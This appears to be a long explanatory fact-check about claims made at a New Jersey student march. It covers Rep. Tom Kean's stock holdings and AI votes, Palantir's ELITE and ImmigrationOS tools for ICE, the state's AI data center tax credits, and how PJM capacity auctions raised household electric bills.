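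Kean had promised to set up a real blind trust. NJ Spotlight News' *Rep. Tom Kean faces scrutiny over his stock portfolio* (2025) reported that he still hadn't by July 2025. By then he had also told the Ethics Committee that he was giving up on it, according to an NJ.com article quoted by the DCCC, the campaign arm of House Democrats. Roberts blamed the committee's rules. Kean wanted to bar the trustee from investing in companies tied to foreign adversaries such as China and from betting against American companies by shorting their stock. The committee doesn't let members give such instructions.

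This is a reasonable complaint about the rules, but it undercuts the idea that Kean had no say in his portfolio. He gave those two instructions to his current advisers, and he could also have told them to avoid companies that his committee oversees, or individual stocks altogether. Other New Jersey politicians have given up individual stocks. Mikie Sherrill, now the governor, sold hers in her first year in Congress and moved the money into exchange-traded funds, which hold a broad mix of companies. Bennett told Gothamist that she had already divested all of hers, though Hayes doesn't report checking this.

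Kean was badly placed to complain about the attention because he had beaten Tom Malinowski, a Democrat, in 2022 partly by attacking his stock trades, some of which Malinowski had failed to disclose on time. Malinowski said, much as Kean later would, that professionals made the decisions, and he eventually put his holdings in a blind trust. In Congress, Kean sponsored bipartisan bills to stop members from profiting from foreign adversaries and from short selling, but neither would have affected his shares in American tech companies.

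### Did he look the other way?

One vote bears directly on whether Kean would be lenient with AI companies. In May 2025 the Energy and Commerce Committee, on which he sat, added an AI clause to the Republicans' tax and spending bill. For ten years, the clause would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Exceptions included laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treat AI like any other technology.

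The bill would have suspended state laws, such as Colorado's on discrimination by AI in hiring and lending, without replacing them. Supporters argued that companies can't work under 50 different sets of rules and that Congress should set one national standard, but the bill did not set one.

The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025. Kean voted for it, and it would have failed if he had voted against it.

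Kean's vote can't fairly be treated as a vote on AI alone, because the bill ran to more than a thousand pages and also covered taxes, Medicaid, food stamps and immigration enforcement. It raised the cap on the federal deduction for state and local taxes, which matters a great deal in a wealthy, high-tax district like NJ-7. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who also voted for the bill, said afterward that she hadn't known about the AI clause and would have opposed the bill if she had. Kean had more reason than Greene to know about the clause, because it came from his own committee.

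The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium, and two days later Kean voted for the final bill, which did not include it. The local argument that followed was about other issues. New Jersey Globe's *Kean raises $932k, stockpiles $1.5 million for re-election campaign* describes Democrats attacking him over Medicaid and food stamps, and Republicans responding by citing the tax deduction.

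Kean's own bills, however, give some evidence, though not much, that he is willing to regulate AI companies. In 2023 he introduced the AI Labeling Act, the House version of a bipartisan Senate bill. It would have put a real but light duty on AI companies by requiring developers to make their systems label AI-generated images, video and audio, and tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. It never became law. In 2025 he and Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, introduced the LIFT AI Act, under which the National Science Foundation would fund teaching materials and teacher training on AI for schools. AI companies are usually happy to support bills of this kind.

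None of this settles Vargas's claim that Kean would look the other way while the companies "pollute our neighborhoods". The moratorium was aimed at AI systems and would probably have left in place most rules on where a data center can go or how much water and power it can use. Neither of Kean's two bills deals with data centers. His votes in the Energy and Commerce Committee on air pollution, power plants and the grid would be a better test of the claim, but the organizers cited none of them.

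On May 8, 2025, five days before the committee began work on the moratorium clause, the Kean Family Partnership bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of Amazon stock. It had already bought Amazon three times that year, starting in January, so the May purchase looks routine. A rule on state AI laws was also unlikely to move Amazon's share price much. But Kean later voted for a measure that Amazon stood to gain from, while his wife and his family's partnership both owned Amazon stock.

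## What does Palantir do for ICE?

Palantir builds software that helps ICE find people it may be able to deport, and ICE officers then arrest them. The banner "Palantir Tracks, ICE Attacks" refers to this, which is also why the marchers singled out a $7,000 gift from one of Palantir's founders.

ICE gets private data from other government agencies and commercial data brokers, and pays Palantir for software that combines it. The known ICE contracts add up to far less than a billion dollars. The students were therefore less accurate about Palantir's business when they said that it makes billions "from providing private data to ICE".

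### From case files to a map of targets

Palantir has worked with ICE since 2010. 404 Media's *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database* reproduces in full the company's own account of the relationship, an internal wiki page that leaked in 2025. For most of those years, Palantir's customer was Homeland Security Investigations, the branch of ICE that pursues crimes such as drug smuggling and human trafficking. Its agents keep their case files, including the personal and criminal records of the people they investigate, in Palantir's Investigative Case Management system (ICM). They also used Palantir's analysis tool FALCON until late 2022, when ICE replaced it with RAVEn, its own system, which was still in development.

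According to the wiki, FALCON had almost 3,700 active users when ICE retired it, and RAVEn still had only a small fraction of that two years later. Palantir had an obvious interest in saying so, but an August 2026 inspector general's report supports this. Agents in six of the 11 field offices examined had largely stopped using RAVEn, which had cost more than $150 million (Tang, 2026, *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*). So ICE had a practical reason to go back to Palantir in 2025, as well as a new president who wanted more deportations.

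That spring, Palantir staff spent three weeks at an ICE lab on a prototype for locating people under a final order to leave the country. In April, ICE expanded the work into a $30 million project called ImmigrationOS. One part combines law enforcement records to help ICE decide whom to arrest first. Another tracks who has left the country voluntarily, and a third matches people in custody with detention space and transport. ICE said it would prioritize violent criminals and people who had overstayed visas. The American Immigration Council's *ICE to Use ImmigrationOS by Palantir* noted that ICE hadn't made clear which data or criteria it would use to identify violent criminals.

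Palantir built ImmigrationOS on top of ICM, according to Biometric Update's *ICE Advances Sole Source Deal With Palantir For New Surveillance Backbone*. ICM is a system for criminal investigators, while ImmigrationOS serves Enforcement and Removal Operations, the branch of ICE that carries out deportations. The Purge Palantir activists interviewed in *Palantir is really toxic* said that Karp had ruled out working with that branch during Trump's first term. The wiki describes the new work as "substantially distinct from our historical scope".

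ELITE, short for Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement, is the tool that best fits the slogan. 404 Media's *'ELITE'* revealed it in January 2026. It gives officers a map, similar to Google Maps, of where people with what ICE calls an "immigration nexus" are concentrated. According to IBTimes UK, selecting a person brings up a photograph, a date of birth, an alien registration number (which identifies an immigrant's government file), a last known address, and a score from 0 to 100 for how reliable that address is. Particle.news' *Guide and Deposition Link ICE Raids to ELITE Targeting App* explains that officers can filter the map by criminal record or location and draw a shape on it to select everyone inside.

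### One person's record

A hypothetical woman in New Jersey overstayed a visa years ago and has a final order of removal. ICE has her photograph, date of birth and alien registration number, but its address for her is out of date.

Two years ago she gave birth at a local hospital. Emergency Medicaid, which covers some care for immigrants without legal status, paid the bill, so the Medicaid program has a newer address for her. KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* describes a July 2025 agreement under which ICE could get that address. A data broker may have a third address, perhaps from an old phone contract.

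ELITE gathers the addresses and scores them. Suppose her current apartment gets a 90. An officer filters the map for people with removal orders, finds her building, opens her dossier and decides whether to send a team to her door. If they arrest her, the logistics part of ImmigrationOS can help find her a detention bed and a seat on a plane. If she has already left the country, the voluntary departure tracker should save the officers the trip, as long as her exit was recorded.

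Her neighbors are also at risk, because officers can go to her building without looking for anyone in particular if the map shows many possible targets there. ICE officers testified in an Oregon lawsuit that they had used ELITE to choose where to make arrests, and one described looking for "target-rich" areas. On October 30, 2025, officers waited in unmarked vehicles outside an apartment complex in Woodburn, a farming community south of Portland. They smashed the window of a van carrying a farmworker to her job, pulled her out and scanned her face with a separate app, Mobile Fortify, which returned two different names. They detained her and about 35 other people that day. One officer testified that his team had verbal instructions to make eight arrests a day.

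The judge in that case, Mustafa Kasubhai, ruled in February 2026 that the pattern of warrantless arrests violated the Fourth and Fifth Amendments. In Oregon, ICE must now get a warrant signed by a supervisor before making a civil immigration arrest, unless officers can document that the person is likely to flee. The ruling concerned how officers made arrests and doesn't appear to stop them from using ELITE to decide where to go.

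The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, describes ELITE much more modestly, as a tool that produces "normalized address data" and isn't a principal basis for legally significant decisions. That classification keeps ELITE out of the "high impact" category of government AI, which would require stricter risk management. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) points out that this description conflicts with the officers' testimony. DHS is right in the narrow sense that an officer, not the app, decides to arrest someone. But choosing which apartment complex to raid is also a serious decision, and nobody outside the government knows how accurate the scores are.

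### Whose data is it?

Three days before the Summit march, *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) reported, based on procurement records, that ICE planned to pay the data broker LexisNexis millions of dollars for continued access to private data. ICE could feed that data into a software platform that Palantir sells.

This distinction may not matter much for the woman in the example. Her address was harmless in a hospital's billing records but became dangerous when someone connected it to her removal order. ICE pays Palantir to make that connection. The students named the wrong product, but they were right that Palantir helps ICE use private information against people.

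In at least one case, ICE also gave private data to Palantir. In December 2025, Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, ruled that Medicaid officials could give ICE basic details, such as home addresses, about immigrants without legal status in the states that had sued. In January, officials sent ICE a file on millions of people, including many who were in the country legally. Chhabria paused the sharing of Medicaid data for immigration enforcement in late May, when the government admitted it had gone beyond his order. NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) later reported from court filings that ICE had passed the data to Palantir.

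Palantir said it had deleted the file on the government's instructions. When the states asked for proof, the government replied that ICE had sent the data over Microsoft Teams and that it was no longer in the chat. The government also produced a redacted transcript in which ICE staff seem to ask Palantir to delete the file. ICE had trouble deleting its own copies. Medicaid officials had mistakenly sent the file a second time before ICE removed it, and a day after the removal, ICE found that half a dozen users still had the January version.

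### What does ICE pay?

Palantir won a $41 million contract for ICM in 2014 and renewed it in 2022 for around $90 million over five years, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Palantir Is Profiting from Trump's Ravenous Appetite for Deportations*. A WIRED article reposted on Wancore puts the 2022 contract's original value at about $17 million and says ICE then raised it five times. The $17 million is probably what ICE committed at the start, and the $90 million what the contract could be worth in total.

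ICE added the $30 million for ImmigrationOS to that contract, and the addition first appeared in the federal spending database on April 11, 2025. ICE said the need was too urgent for competitive bidding, and OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir* explains that using an existing contract let the agency skip the bidding. The money covered only the first five and a half months of a two-year job. The $29.9 million agreement linked to ELITE began that September, as that period ended, so it may continue the same work.

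| Date | Work for ICE | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | ICM | $41 million |
| September 2022 | ICM, five-year renewal | about $90 million |
| April 2025 | ImmigrationOS | $30 million |
| September 2025 | ELITE | $29.9 million |
| June 2026 | Modernizing ICM | about $45.8 million |

These contracts total about $237 million over 12 years. That figure leaves out FALCON and may count some money twice, because several awards build on the same contract. The true total would have to be more than eight times this figure for "billions" to be right. The three awards since April 2025, the period the marchers were most concerned about, total about $106 million.

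"Billions" does describe Palantir's federal business as a whole. Its revenue from the US government was $809 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tang, or more than $3 billion a year at that rate. Six months before the march, Janoski (2026) reported in *Immigrant rights group targets N.J. Democrats over campaign cash from Palantir* that Make the Road New Jersey itself put Palantir's contracts with all federal agencies at more than $2.5 billion. The students, or whoever wrote the press release, may have attributed that total to ICE.

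Much of the money comes from the military. The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions a $10 billion Army contract. On the day of the march, *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) reported awards that could be worth slightly more than all the ICE contracts in the table combined. Fortune (2025) reported that Palantir also has a contract with US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which handles green cards and is separate from ICE.

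ICE's dependence on Palantir is growing faster than one would guess from the dollar amounts. In October 2026, ICE published a plan to move the case records used in visa screening onto Foundry, Palantir's main data platform. It canceled a competition for a contract worth $5 million to $10 million and gave no price for the move. Tang argues that each system ICE moves to Palantir makes it cheaper to move the next one and harder to leave. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues raise the legal concern that if ICE can skip a competition because it already relies on Palantir, it may never have to hold one again.

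### Does Palantir track protesters with facial recognition?

An organizer at the masked protest outside Palantir's New York office told Tech Brew that people there feared the company would track their identities "because we're here". The Purge Palantir activists have asserted that Palantir's software uses facial recognition on people protesting deportations, but they gave no evidence in their netzpolitik.org interview.

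In June 2026, Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, told Congress that his department had used facial recognition on protesters outside Delaney Hall, an immigration detention center in Newark, about a dozen miles from Summit. *ICE denies having a protester database* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reported the remark without mentioning Palantir. The app ICE officers used to scan faces in Oregon was separate from ELITE. Nothing so far shows that Palantir supplies the facial recognition.

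Palantir's software does seem to have a role in what happens to the information afterward. In October, seven weeks after the New York protest, Political Wire's *ICE Has Been Dumping Protester Photos Into a Database* (2026) quoted a WIRED report on newly unsealed court filings from Maine. According to the filings, DHS agents had used a Palantir-built database to store information about people observing ICE operations. InternetUA's *ICE могли збирати досьє на протестувальників у базі Palantir* (2026) identifies the database as ICM and says the files may have included photographs and license plate numbers. The plaintiffs say agents labeled some of them a "threat to law enforcement" or a "professional protester".

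One plaintiff, an occupational therapist named Xenia Pantos, stopped a car for a few minutes in January to watch masked agents in Portland, Maine. Hours later, a man who said he was from DHS phoned the car's owner, Pantos's spouse, Carly Williams. Williams said he warned that people who did such things were going on a domestic terrorist watch list. Two months later, when the couple drove back from Canada in a different car, a border officer asked about the car Pantos had driven that January morning.

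DHS calls the Maine lawsuit baseless and denies running a database of domestic terrorists. Todd Lyons, then the acting head of ICE, told members of Congress in April that the agency had no database of protesters and that DHS had no "separate, standalone database" of people its officers had encountered but not arrested. He also wrote that ICE keeps information on such people as official government records. Those statements can all be true if the records are in ICM, which ICE built up for other purposes. Scarlet Kim, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, pointed out in June that Lyons hadn't ruled out the use of existing databases.

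The New York protesters were therefore probably wrong about who scans faces, but they had good reason to worry about Palantir's software. No evidence has emerged that ICE recorded anyone at the New York or Summit protests.

### Palantir's defense

Palantir says that it only processes data for its customers, who own the data and control access to it. In a January 2026 statement quoted by IBTimes UK, it said it plays no active role in how customers collect or use data. In the leaked wiki, it argues that immigration records are fragmented and often wrong, which leads to bad arrests. It says better software should help ICE concentrate on serious criminals and keep track of changes in people's legal status, including changes in their favor. It also concedes that "there will be failures in the removal operations process".

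Accuracy matters, because an officer with a wrong address may well break down the wrong door. But the argument depends on ICE using better information to be more selective. In Woodburn, officers used the software to find a place where they could arrest a lot of people, and a more accurate map would have made that easier. The claim that Palantir is only a processor is also weak. It fits the Medicaid file, but Palantir's staff helped design the tools for finding people, and according to the wiki, the company was "aligned" with the purpose.

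Laura Rivera of Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, told 404 Media that Palantir's language about fair treatment "inverts the reality" of deportations carried out in defiance of the courts. Before ELITE became public, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had warned against merging government records into one searchable system, and it saw the app as proof that its warning was justified. In May 2025, 13 former Palantir employees signed an open letter accusing the company's leaders of abandoning its founding principles by working with the Trump administration.

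According to the wiki, Palantir was also working with ICE to update the privacy assessments that federal agencies must publish. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reported that more than a year later, the government still hadn't published one for ELITE. Five ICE officials told Loftus that the app comes standard on every deportation officer's phone, and an officer from the recent hiring surge said new recruits could open it before they had cleared a full background check. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former senior DHS official, said this allowed unvetted people to misuse the data.

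### Why students in New Jersey cared

On February 3, 2026, students in Plainfield, which, like Summit, is in Union County, walked out of class chanting "ICE off the streets". *Plainfield students walk out of class to protest ICE activity* (Portorreal, 2026) reported that recent raids in the state had prompted the walkout. "I don't want to be afraid that my mom won't come home," one student said. Others walked out in support of classmates whom ICE had detained. The mayor, Adrian Mapp, praised the turnout and said that the city's police would not cooperate with ICE.

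The walkout came less than a month after an ICE officer shot and killed Renee Good, a US citizen, in Minneapolis. By summer, ICE was more visible in New Jersey. Police and federal agents arrested dozens of people in connection with the protests at Delaney Hall. Janoski's paper, The Jersey Vindicator, reported that the federal government had paid $129.3 million for a New Jersey warehouse that it planned to turn into another large detention center. ICE arrested more than 51,000 people nationwide in July, a monthly record.

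It is unknown whether any of the Plainfield students marched in Summit six months later. Make the Road New Jersey, whose political arm helped organize the march, is based in Elizabeth, at the other end of the same county. It works with the kind of families the Plainfield students were worried about. If a teenager's parent could be deported, an app that shows officers where that parent lives is a more immediate reason to march than anything a chatbot does.

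## Do New Jersey households pay for AI data centers, as the marchers said?

New Jersey households do pay for AI data centers, mostly through their electric bills. In 2026, data centers probably added about $11 a month to the bill of a household with moderate air conditioning. The state's tax credits will cost little more than $1 a month per electricity customer, and those payments had probably not begun when the students marched.

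The youth speaker in Summit said families pay for Big Tech through tax credits, electric bills and ICE's use of their data. The first two costs are real, but Kean controlled neither. State lawmakers created the credits, and a regional grid operator runs the auctions that pushed up the bills.

### The tax credits

In July 2024, then-Governor Phil Murphy signed a law offering up to $500 million in tax credits to AI companies and large AI data centers. The state Senate passed it 40 to 0 and the Assembly 60 to 14, according to *New Jersey gave data centers $500 million* (Devine, 2026), an opinion article critical of the program.

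The New Jersey Economic Development Authority's page *Next New Jersey Program* lists the program's terms. To qualify, a company had to invest at least $100 million and create 100 new full-time jobs, each paying at least 120% of the county's median salary. More than half of its staff or revenue had to be in AI, and it had to work with a New Jersey research university or with local startups. Its award was the smallest of three amounts: $250 million, 25% of its investment, or 0.1% of its investment multiplied by the number of new jobs.

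Only CoreWeave, a New Jersey company that rents out computing power for AI, won an award. It promised 143 jobs at the $1.8 billion data center it is building in Kenilworth, according to Inside Climate News' *Amid Affordability Crisis, New Jersey Hands $250 Million Tax Break*. Multiplying 0.1% of $1.8 billion, or $1.8 million, by the 143 jobs gives about $257 million, so CoreWeave qualified for the $250 million maximum. The authority's board approved the award on November 12, 2025, with 11 votes in favor, according to NJEDA's *Minutes of the Meeting* (2025).

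CoreWeave is to get $50 million a year in credits for five years if it keeps the jobs in New Jersey for ten years, and the state can cut or revoke the credits if it doesn't. The company expected to open the data center in early 2027. Spread over the 3.6 million electricity customers mentioned in a state press release, the credits come to about $14 per customer a year.

The net cost could be lower. Tim Sullivan, the authority's chief executive, told RE-NJ, a real estate publication, that an investment of this size brings in "an enormous amount of tax revenue" for the state and local governments. CoreWeave also agreed to invest $25 million in a collaboration meant to help New Jersey startups. But the tax revenue is a benefit of the credits only if CoreWeave would otherwise have built somewhere else, and it started construction in September 2025, two months before the board voted. The company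 may already have been confident of getting the credits, but the timing still supports the doubts of Peter Chen of New Jersey Policy Perspective, a think tank, who asked Inside Climate News why a booming industry needs a subsidy.

Ben Dziobek, who runs the Climate Revolution Action Network, one of the groups behind the march, put the cost at $2.2 million per job (Keating, 2026, *New Jersey pauses program used to dole out tax breaks*). Dividing $250 million by 143 jobs gives about $1.75 million per job.

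The state was already closing the program by the time of the march. The authority stopped taking applications in June 2026, under the new governor, Mikie Sherrill. The Assembly then voted 74 to 4 to cancel the unclaimed $250 million, and the Senate followed within days. One of the bill's sponsors, Andrew Macurdy, a Democratic assemblyman from Summit, said AI data centers were "no longer the best use of state resources" (Seewald, 2026, *Legislature votes to eliminate $250 million in AI data center tax credits*). Sherrill signed the bill on August 27, two weeks after the march. The march can't have influenced the legislature's vote, and it probably didn't affect Sherrill's decision to sign the bill.

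The law did not change CoreWeave's award. The $250 million in credits it canceled went back to two older programs that subsidize other kinds of development, so taxpayers didn't save that money. CoreWeave's credits came out of the same two programs, so without the AI program, the state might have given them to other companies.

### How a data center in Virginia raises a bill in Summit

Summit is on the same regional grid as northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. PJM Interconnection runs this grid, which serves 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. Customers on the grid pay power plants for electricity and also for promising to be available when demand is highest. PJM buys these promises, known as capacity, at auctions held from about 10 months to two years in advance.

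Before an auction, PJM forecasts the highest demand in the year the auction covers and adds a safety margin. Power plant owners offer their capacity at the lowest price they will accept, and PJM takes the cheapest offers first until it has enough. The last offer it takes sets the price for every plant, including old ones whose owners would have accepted much less. The companies that supply households pay that price according to how much their customers use at peak times, and pass the cost on in their rates.

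A small rise in demand can therefore be very expensive. Suppose PJM needs 100 units of capacity and the last one costs $50. PJM pays $50 for each unit, or $5,000 in total. If new data centers raise the need to 105 units and the last one costs $300, PJM pays $300 for each unit, or $31,500 in total.

Something like this happened in July 2024, when the price for most of the region rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day to $269.92. In the zone that includes New Jersey, the earlier price was higher, roughly $55. OPIS's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time* gives the three prices since then. The last column below shows the monthly cost for a household that uses 2.5 kilowatts when demand on the grid peaks.

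| Auction | Year covered (from June) | Price per megawatt per day | Monthly cost for the household |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 2024–25 | about $55 in New Jersey | about $4 |
| July 2024 | 2025–26 | $269.92 | $20.24 |
| July 2025 | 2026–27 | $329.17 | $24.69 |
| December 2025 | 2027–28 | $333.44 | $25.01 |
| July 2026 | 2028–29 | $325.00 | $24.38 |

New Jersey households began paying the higher price in June 2025, when their average electric bill rose by about 17% to 20%, depending on the utility.

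### One household's bill

PJM's independent market monitor estimated that data centers added $7.3 billion to the cost of the July 2025 auction, or 45% of the $16.1 billion total, according to Energy Central's *Data centers ‘primary reason’ for high PJM capacity prices*. Data centers accounted for about half of the $30.8 billion combined cost of that auction and the one before it.

Suppose the household in the table pays $180 a month for electricity and uses 2.5 kilowatts, or 0.0025 megawatts, on a July afternoon with the air conditioning on. When the students marched, it was paying 0.0025 × $329.17 × 30 days, or $24.69 a month, for capacity. If data centers caused 45% of that, they added about $11 a month, or 6% of the bill. That is $134 a year, nearly ten times the household's share of the CoreWeave credits. An apartment that uses one kilowatt at the peak would pay about $4.50 a month for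 data centers, and a big house that uses five would pay about $22.

PJM's own estimate is much smaller because it counts only the increase over the year before, when prices had already jumped. PJM expected the July 2025 auction to add 1.5% to 5% to some customers' bills, according to Energy Central's *PJM’s latest capacity auction*. The household in the example would pay $4.45 more than in the previous year, or 2.5% of its bill, which fits PJM's range.

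Researchers at Rutgers University seem to contradict the marchers. In an earlier study, they asked whether data centers were raising New Jersey's electric bills and answered "mostly not yet", as they recall in the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Understanding How Residents Truly Feel About Data Centers and Energy Bills* (2026). But the study's data ended in 2024, before the June 2025 increase.

A better reason for caution is that the auction price depends on a forecast. PJM's peak forecast had grown by 5,250 megawatts since the previous auction, and PJM (2025) attributed nearly 5,100 of those to data centers. Developers may never build some of these data centers, in which case households will have paid extra for demand that never appeared. The monitor itself warned that the projections could be badly wrong.

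The price would be higher without a cap. PJM, the governors of all 13 states and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates PJM, agreed on a maximum and a minimum price for four auctions, according to the American Public Power Association. PJM (2026) announced that the July 2026 auction hit the maximum and still ended 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM wanted. While the price is at the cap, another data center can't raise it but does add to the shortage and so to the risk of blackouts.

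Stopping a single local data center would hardly change residents' bills. CoreWeave says its Kenilworth site could need up to 250 megawatts, which is less than 0.2% of the capacity PJM bought in July. Residents may have other good reasons to oppose the site.

### What else raised the bills?

Data centers were one cause of the 2024 jump. PJM also attributed it to the retirement of old power plants and to new rules that gave many of the remaining plants less credit for reliability.

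New plants have been slow to replace the old ones. The July 2026 auction attracted only about 525 megawatts of new or upgraded capacity, according to Power Magazine, even after two years of very high prices. The Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group in Chicago, told Utility Dive that the market was breaking under data center demand and a "dysfunctional interconnection queue", the waiting list for new plants to connect to the grid.

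These explanations overlap. The monitor's estimate compares the actual auction with one without data centers. A similar comparison with an auction in which no plants had retired would probably also show a large saving, and the two shares could add up to more than 100%. So data centers can be responsible for about half of the cost even if other causes account for more than the remaining half.

New Jersey's utilities also spend heavily on local lines and substations. Until July 2026, they could build many of these "supplemental" projects without state approval. According to the state's press release, such projects cost New Jersey customers $14.7 billion between 2008 and 2025. The state accounts for 12% of PJM's demand but nearly 22% of this spending. Split equally among 3.6 million customers over that period, the cost is about $19 a month each. That is more than the example household pays for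 data centers, though businesses cover a large part of it. Most of the spending period came before the AI boom, so these projects better explain why bills were already high than why they jumped in 2025.

### Do data centers pay their own way?

The industry argues that data centers can make electricity cheaper for everyone else. According to the New Jersey State Policy Lab's summary of the argument, data centers are large, predictable customers, and developers pay for most of the equipment needed to connect them.

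This can be true for the local network. If ten customers share a $1,000 power line equally, each pays $100. If a data center joins and uses as much of the line as two of them, each of the original ten pays about $83. But the saving may disappear if the line has no room to spare and the utility has to build a second one. The argument is much weaker for capacity, because PJM has none to spare and a new customer pushes up the price for all the others.

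In July 2026, Sherrill signed a New Jersey law that puts data centers larger than 50 megawatts in a separate rate class, so that utilities can't charge households for equipment built to serve the data centers. For at least ten years, owners must pay for at least 85% of the power they request, according to Utility Dive. If CoreWeave's site came under the law and requested 250 megawatts, it would have to pay for 212.5 even if it used only 100. That protects other customers if a utility builds a substation for a data center that then sits half empty. Owners can avoid some of these terms by agreeing to use less power when the grid is strained or by bringing their own new power supplies.

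Murphy let a similar bill die without his signature before he left office. He did sign a law ordering the state's Board of Public Utilities to study how data centers affect utility bills, according to EnviroPolitics' *New law directs the Board of Public Utilities to study the relationship*.

The July law applies only in New Jersey, so it can stop a data center in Kenilworth from passing on the cost of its substation but can't stop data centers in Virginia from raising the capacity price in Summit. Sherrill's office said that all the energy measures from its first six months, including this law, would save customers more than $1 billion a year. Knapp (2026) wrote in *Sherrill signs energy package targeting utilities and data centers* that long-term savings "remain to be seen". Sherrill gave every customer a $25 credit, which would cover the example household's data center costs for a little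 over two months.

### Water and pollution

The students also said that data centers use up drinking water and pollute neighborhoods. There is little evidence for this in New Jersey, and no public measurements of water use or pollution at an AI data center in the state have turned up. The one in Kenilworth had not yet opened, so its computers had used no water, though its construction may have affected neighbors.

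Concerns about water and noise are reasonable. The Rutgers researchers note that a single data center can use millions of gallons of water for cooling, and that neighbors elsewhere complain of constant noise from cooling systems and diesel generators. Residents of Kenilworth and Vineland, a city in southern New Jersey with its own data center dispute, have raised the same issues at public meetings, according to NJBIZ's *Stockton poll*. But water use depends heavily on the design. Systems that cool by evaporation use far more than those that reuse the same water, so one site's water use is a poor guide to another's.

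Better data may come from a law Sherrill signed the same day she ended the tax credits, which requires data centers to report their energy and water use to the state twice a year. The reports must include peak daily water use, the source of the water and any backup power supplies, according to Insider NJ's *Governor Sherrill Delivers All Four Pillars of Data Center Plan* (2026). Dziobek objected that companies will submit their own numbers without an independent audit and that the law doesn't limit how much energy or water they use. Critics also said the state would keep some of the information from the public, according to Knapp's *Sherrill acts on data centers. Critics want more* (2026). Dziobek said in the same article that "we already know" data centers are wasting drinking water, but nobody has published figures that would show this for New Jersey.

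Secrecy is also a problem before construction starts. In October, the state Senate passed a bill to ban nondisclosure agreements that keep data center plans out of public review, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026).

### What do New Jersey residents think?

Most New Jersey voters agreed with the students about tax breaks. In an April 2026 poll of 642 registered voters, 72% opposed offering tech companies tax breaks or subsidies to attract data centers, and 18% supported it, according to Stockton University's *AI and Data Centers*. A majority, 56%, supported banning data centers in their own town, and 22% opposed a ban. The most popular idea, supported by 84%, was requiring large data centers to supply their own new sources of electricity.

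In another April poll, by Fairleigh Dickinson University, 65% favored a temporary halt to data center construction until New Jersey builds more power plants. That is a milder proposal than the open-ended moratorium some environmental groups want. A union of operating engineers, whose members work on construction sites and in power plants, sponsored the poll. *Most NJ voters want temporary halt to building data centers, poll finds* (Friedman, 2026) reported strong support in both parties. The poll's director said voters blame data centers for their higher bills "rightly or wrongly".

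At least 38 towns had voted to block new data centers by late August without waiting for the state to act, according to the Climate Revolution Action Network.

### What could a member of Congress do?

Kean had no vote on CoreWeave's tax credits, the new rate class or the water reports, which were state matters. PJM sets the auction rules, subject to FERC's approval, and governors played a large part in getting the price cap. But Congress writes the laws that FERC enforces, and Kean's committee, Energy and Commerce, oversees FERC. He could have pushed for faster grid connections or for rules that make data centers bring their own power. He had a specific opportunity that summer, because PJM was preparing to ask FERC for new rules on connecting data centers, according to Utility Dive.

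In 2025, Kean voted for a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws. The Center for American Progress Action, a progressive advocacy group, said the ban would have covered state laws that restrict or tax data centers. The ban's wording makes that doubtful, but a company could have used the ban to challenge New Jersey's new rules in court.

Kean had the most direct say over federal taxes. A tax break called bonus depreciation lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment, such as servers, in the year they start using it instead of over several years. Three weeks before the march, a senator introduced the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would deny the break to AI data centers. A week before the march, Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, went further and proposed a new tax on data center operations, according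 to Roundtable Weekly's *Senate Proposal Would Impose Tax Penalties on Data Centers* (2026).

The 2025 tax and spending law, which Kean voted for, restored full bonus depreciation and made it permanent. Businesses of all kinds can claim it, so it was hardly a favor to AI companies in particular. But if the students wanted to blame Kean for a tax break that helps pay for data centers, bonus depreciation was a much better example than New Jersey's credits.

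## How much AI money was in the 2026 elections, and would refusing donations keep it out?

AI super PACs spent about $79 million on House and Senate races in the 2026 cycle. The organizers of the Summit march cited more than $200 million raised for the midterms. That is close to what the two biggest groups said they had raised, but only about half of it appears in FEC records, and some of it was given on the condition that it not be used in elections.

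Even if every candidate had refused donations from AI companies and their executives, the super PACs could still have spent the $79 million, because none of it went to candidates. NJ-7 was unusual in that most of the known AI money in the race came from direct donations, because no AI super PAC is known to have spent anything there.

### Where does the $200 million come from?

The organizers' number may come from CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), which reported five weeks before the march that the two largest AI groups had raised more than $200 million combined. CNBC relied on totals that the groups provided. The groups are Leading the Future, which favors light regulation, and Public First Action, which wants stricter rules. They spent much of the year fighting each other, so if the organizers used this figure, their number combines money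 raised by opposing sides.

| Network | Raised, by its own account | Raised, according to FEC records | Spent on congressional races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | more than $140 million (April 2026) | $80.8 million (December) | $37.6 million (December) |
| Public First | more than $80 million (June 2026) | $12.9 million (October) | $23.3 million (October) |

The networks' own totals come from two 2026 Axios articles, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. The other figures come from *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, two pages by Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks tech money.

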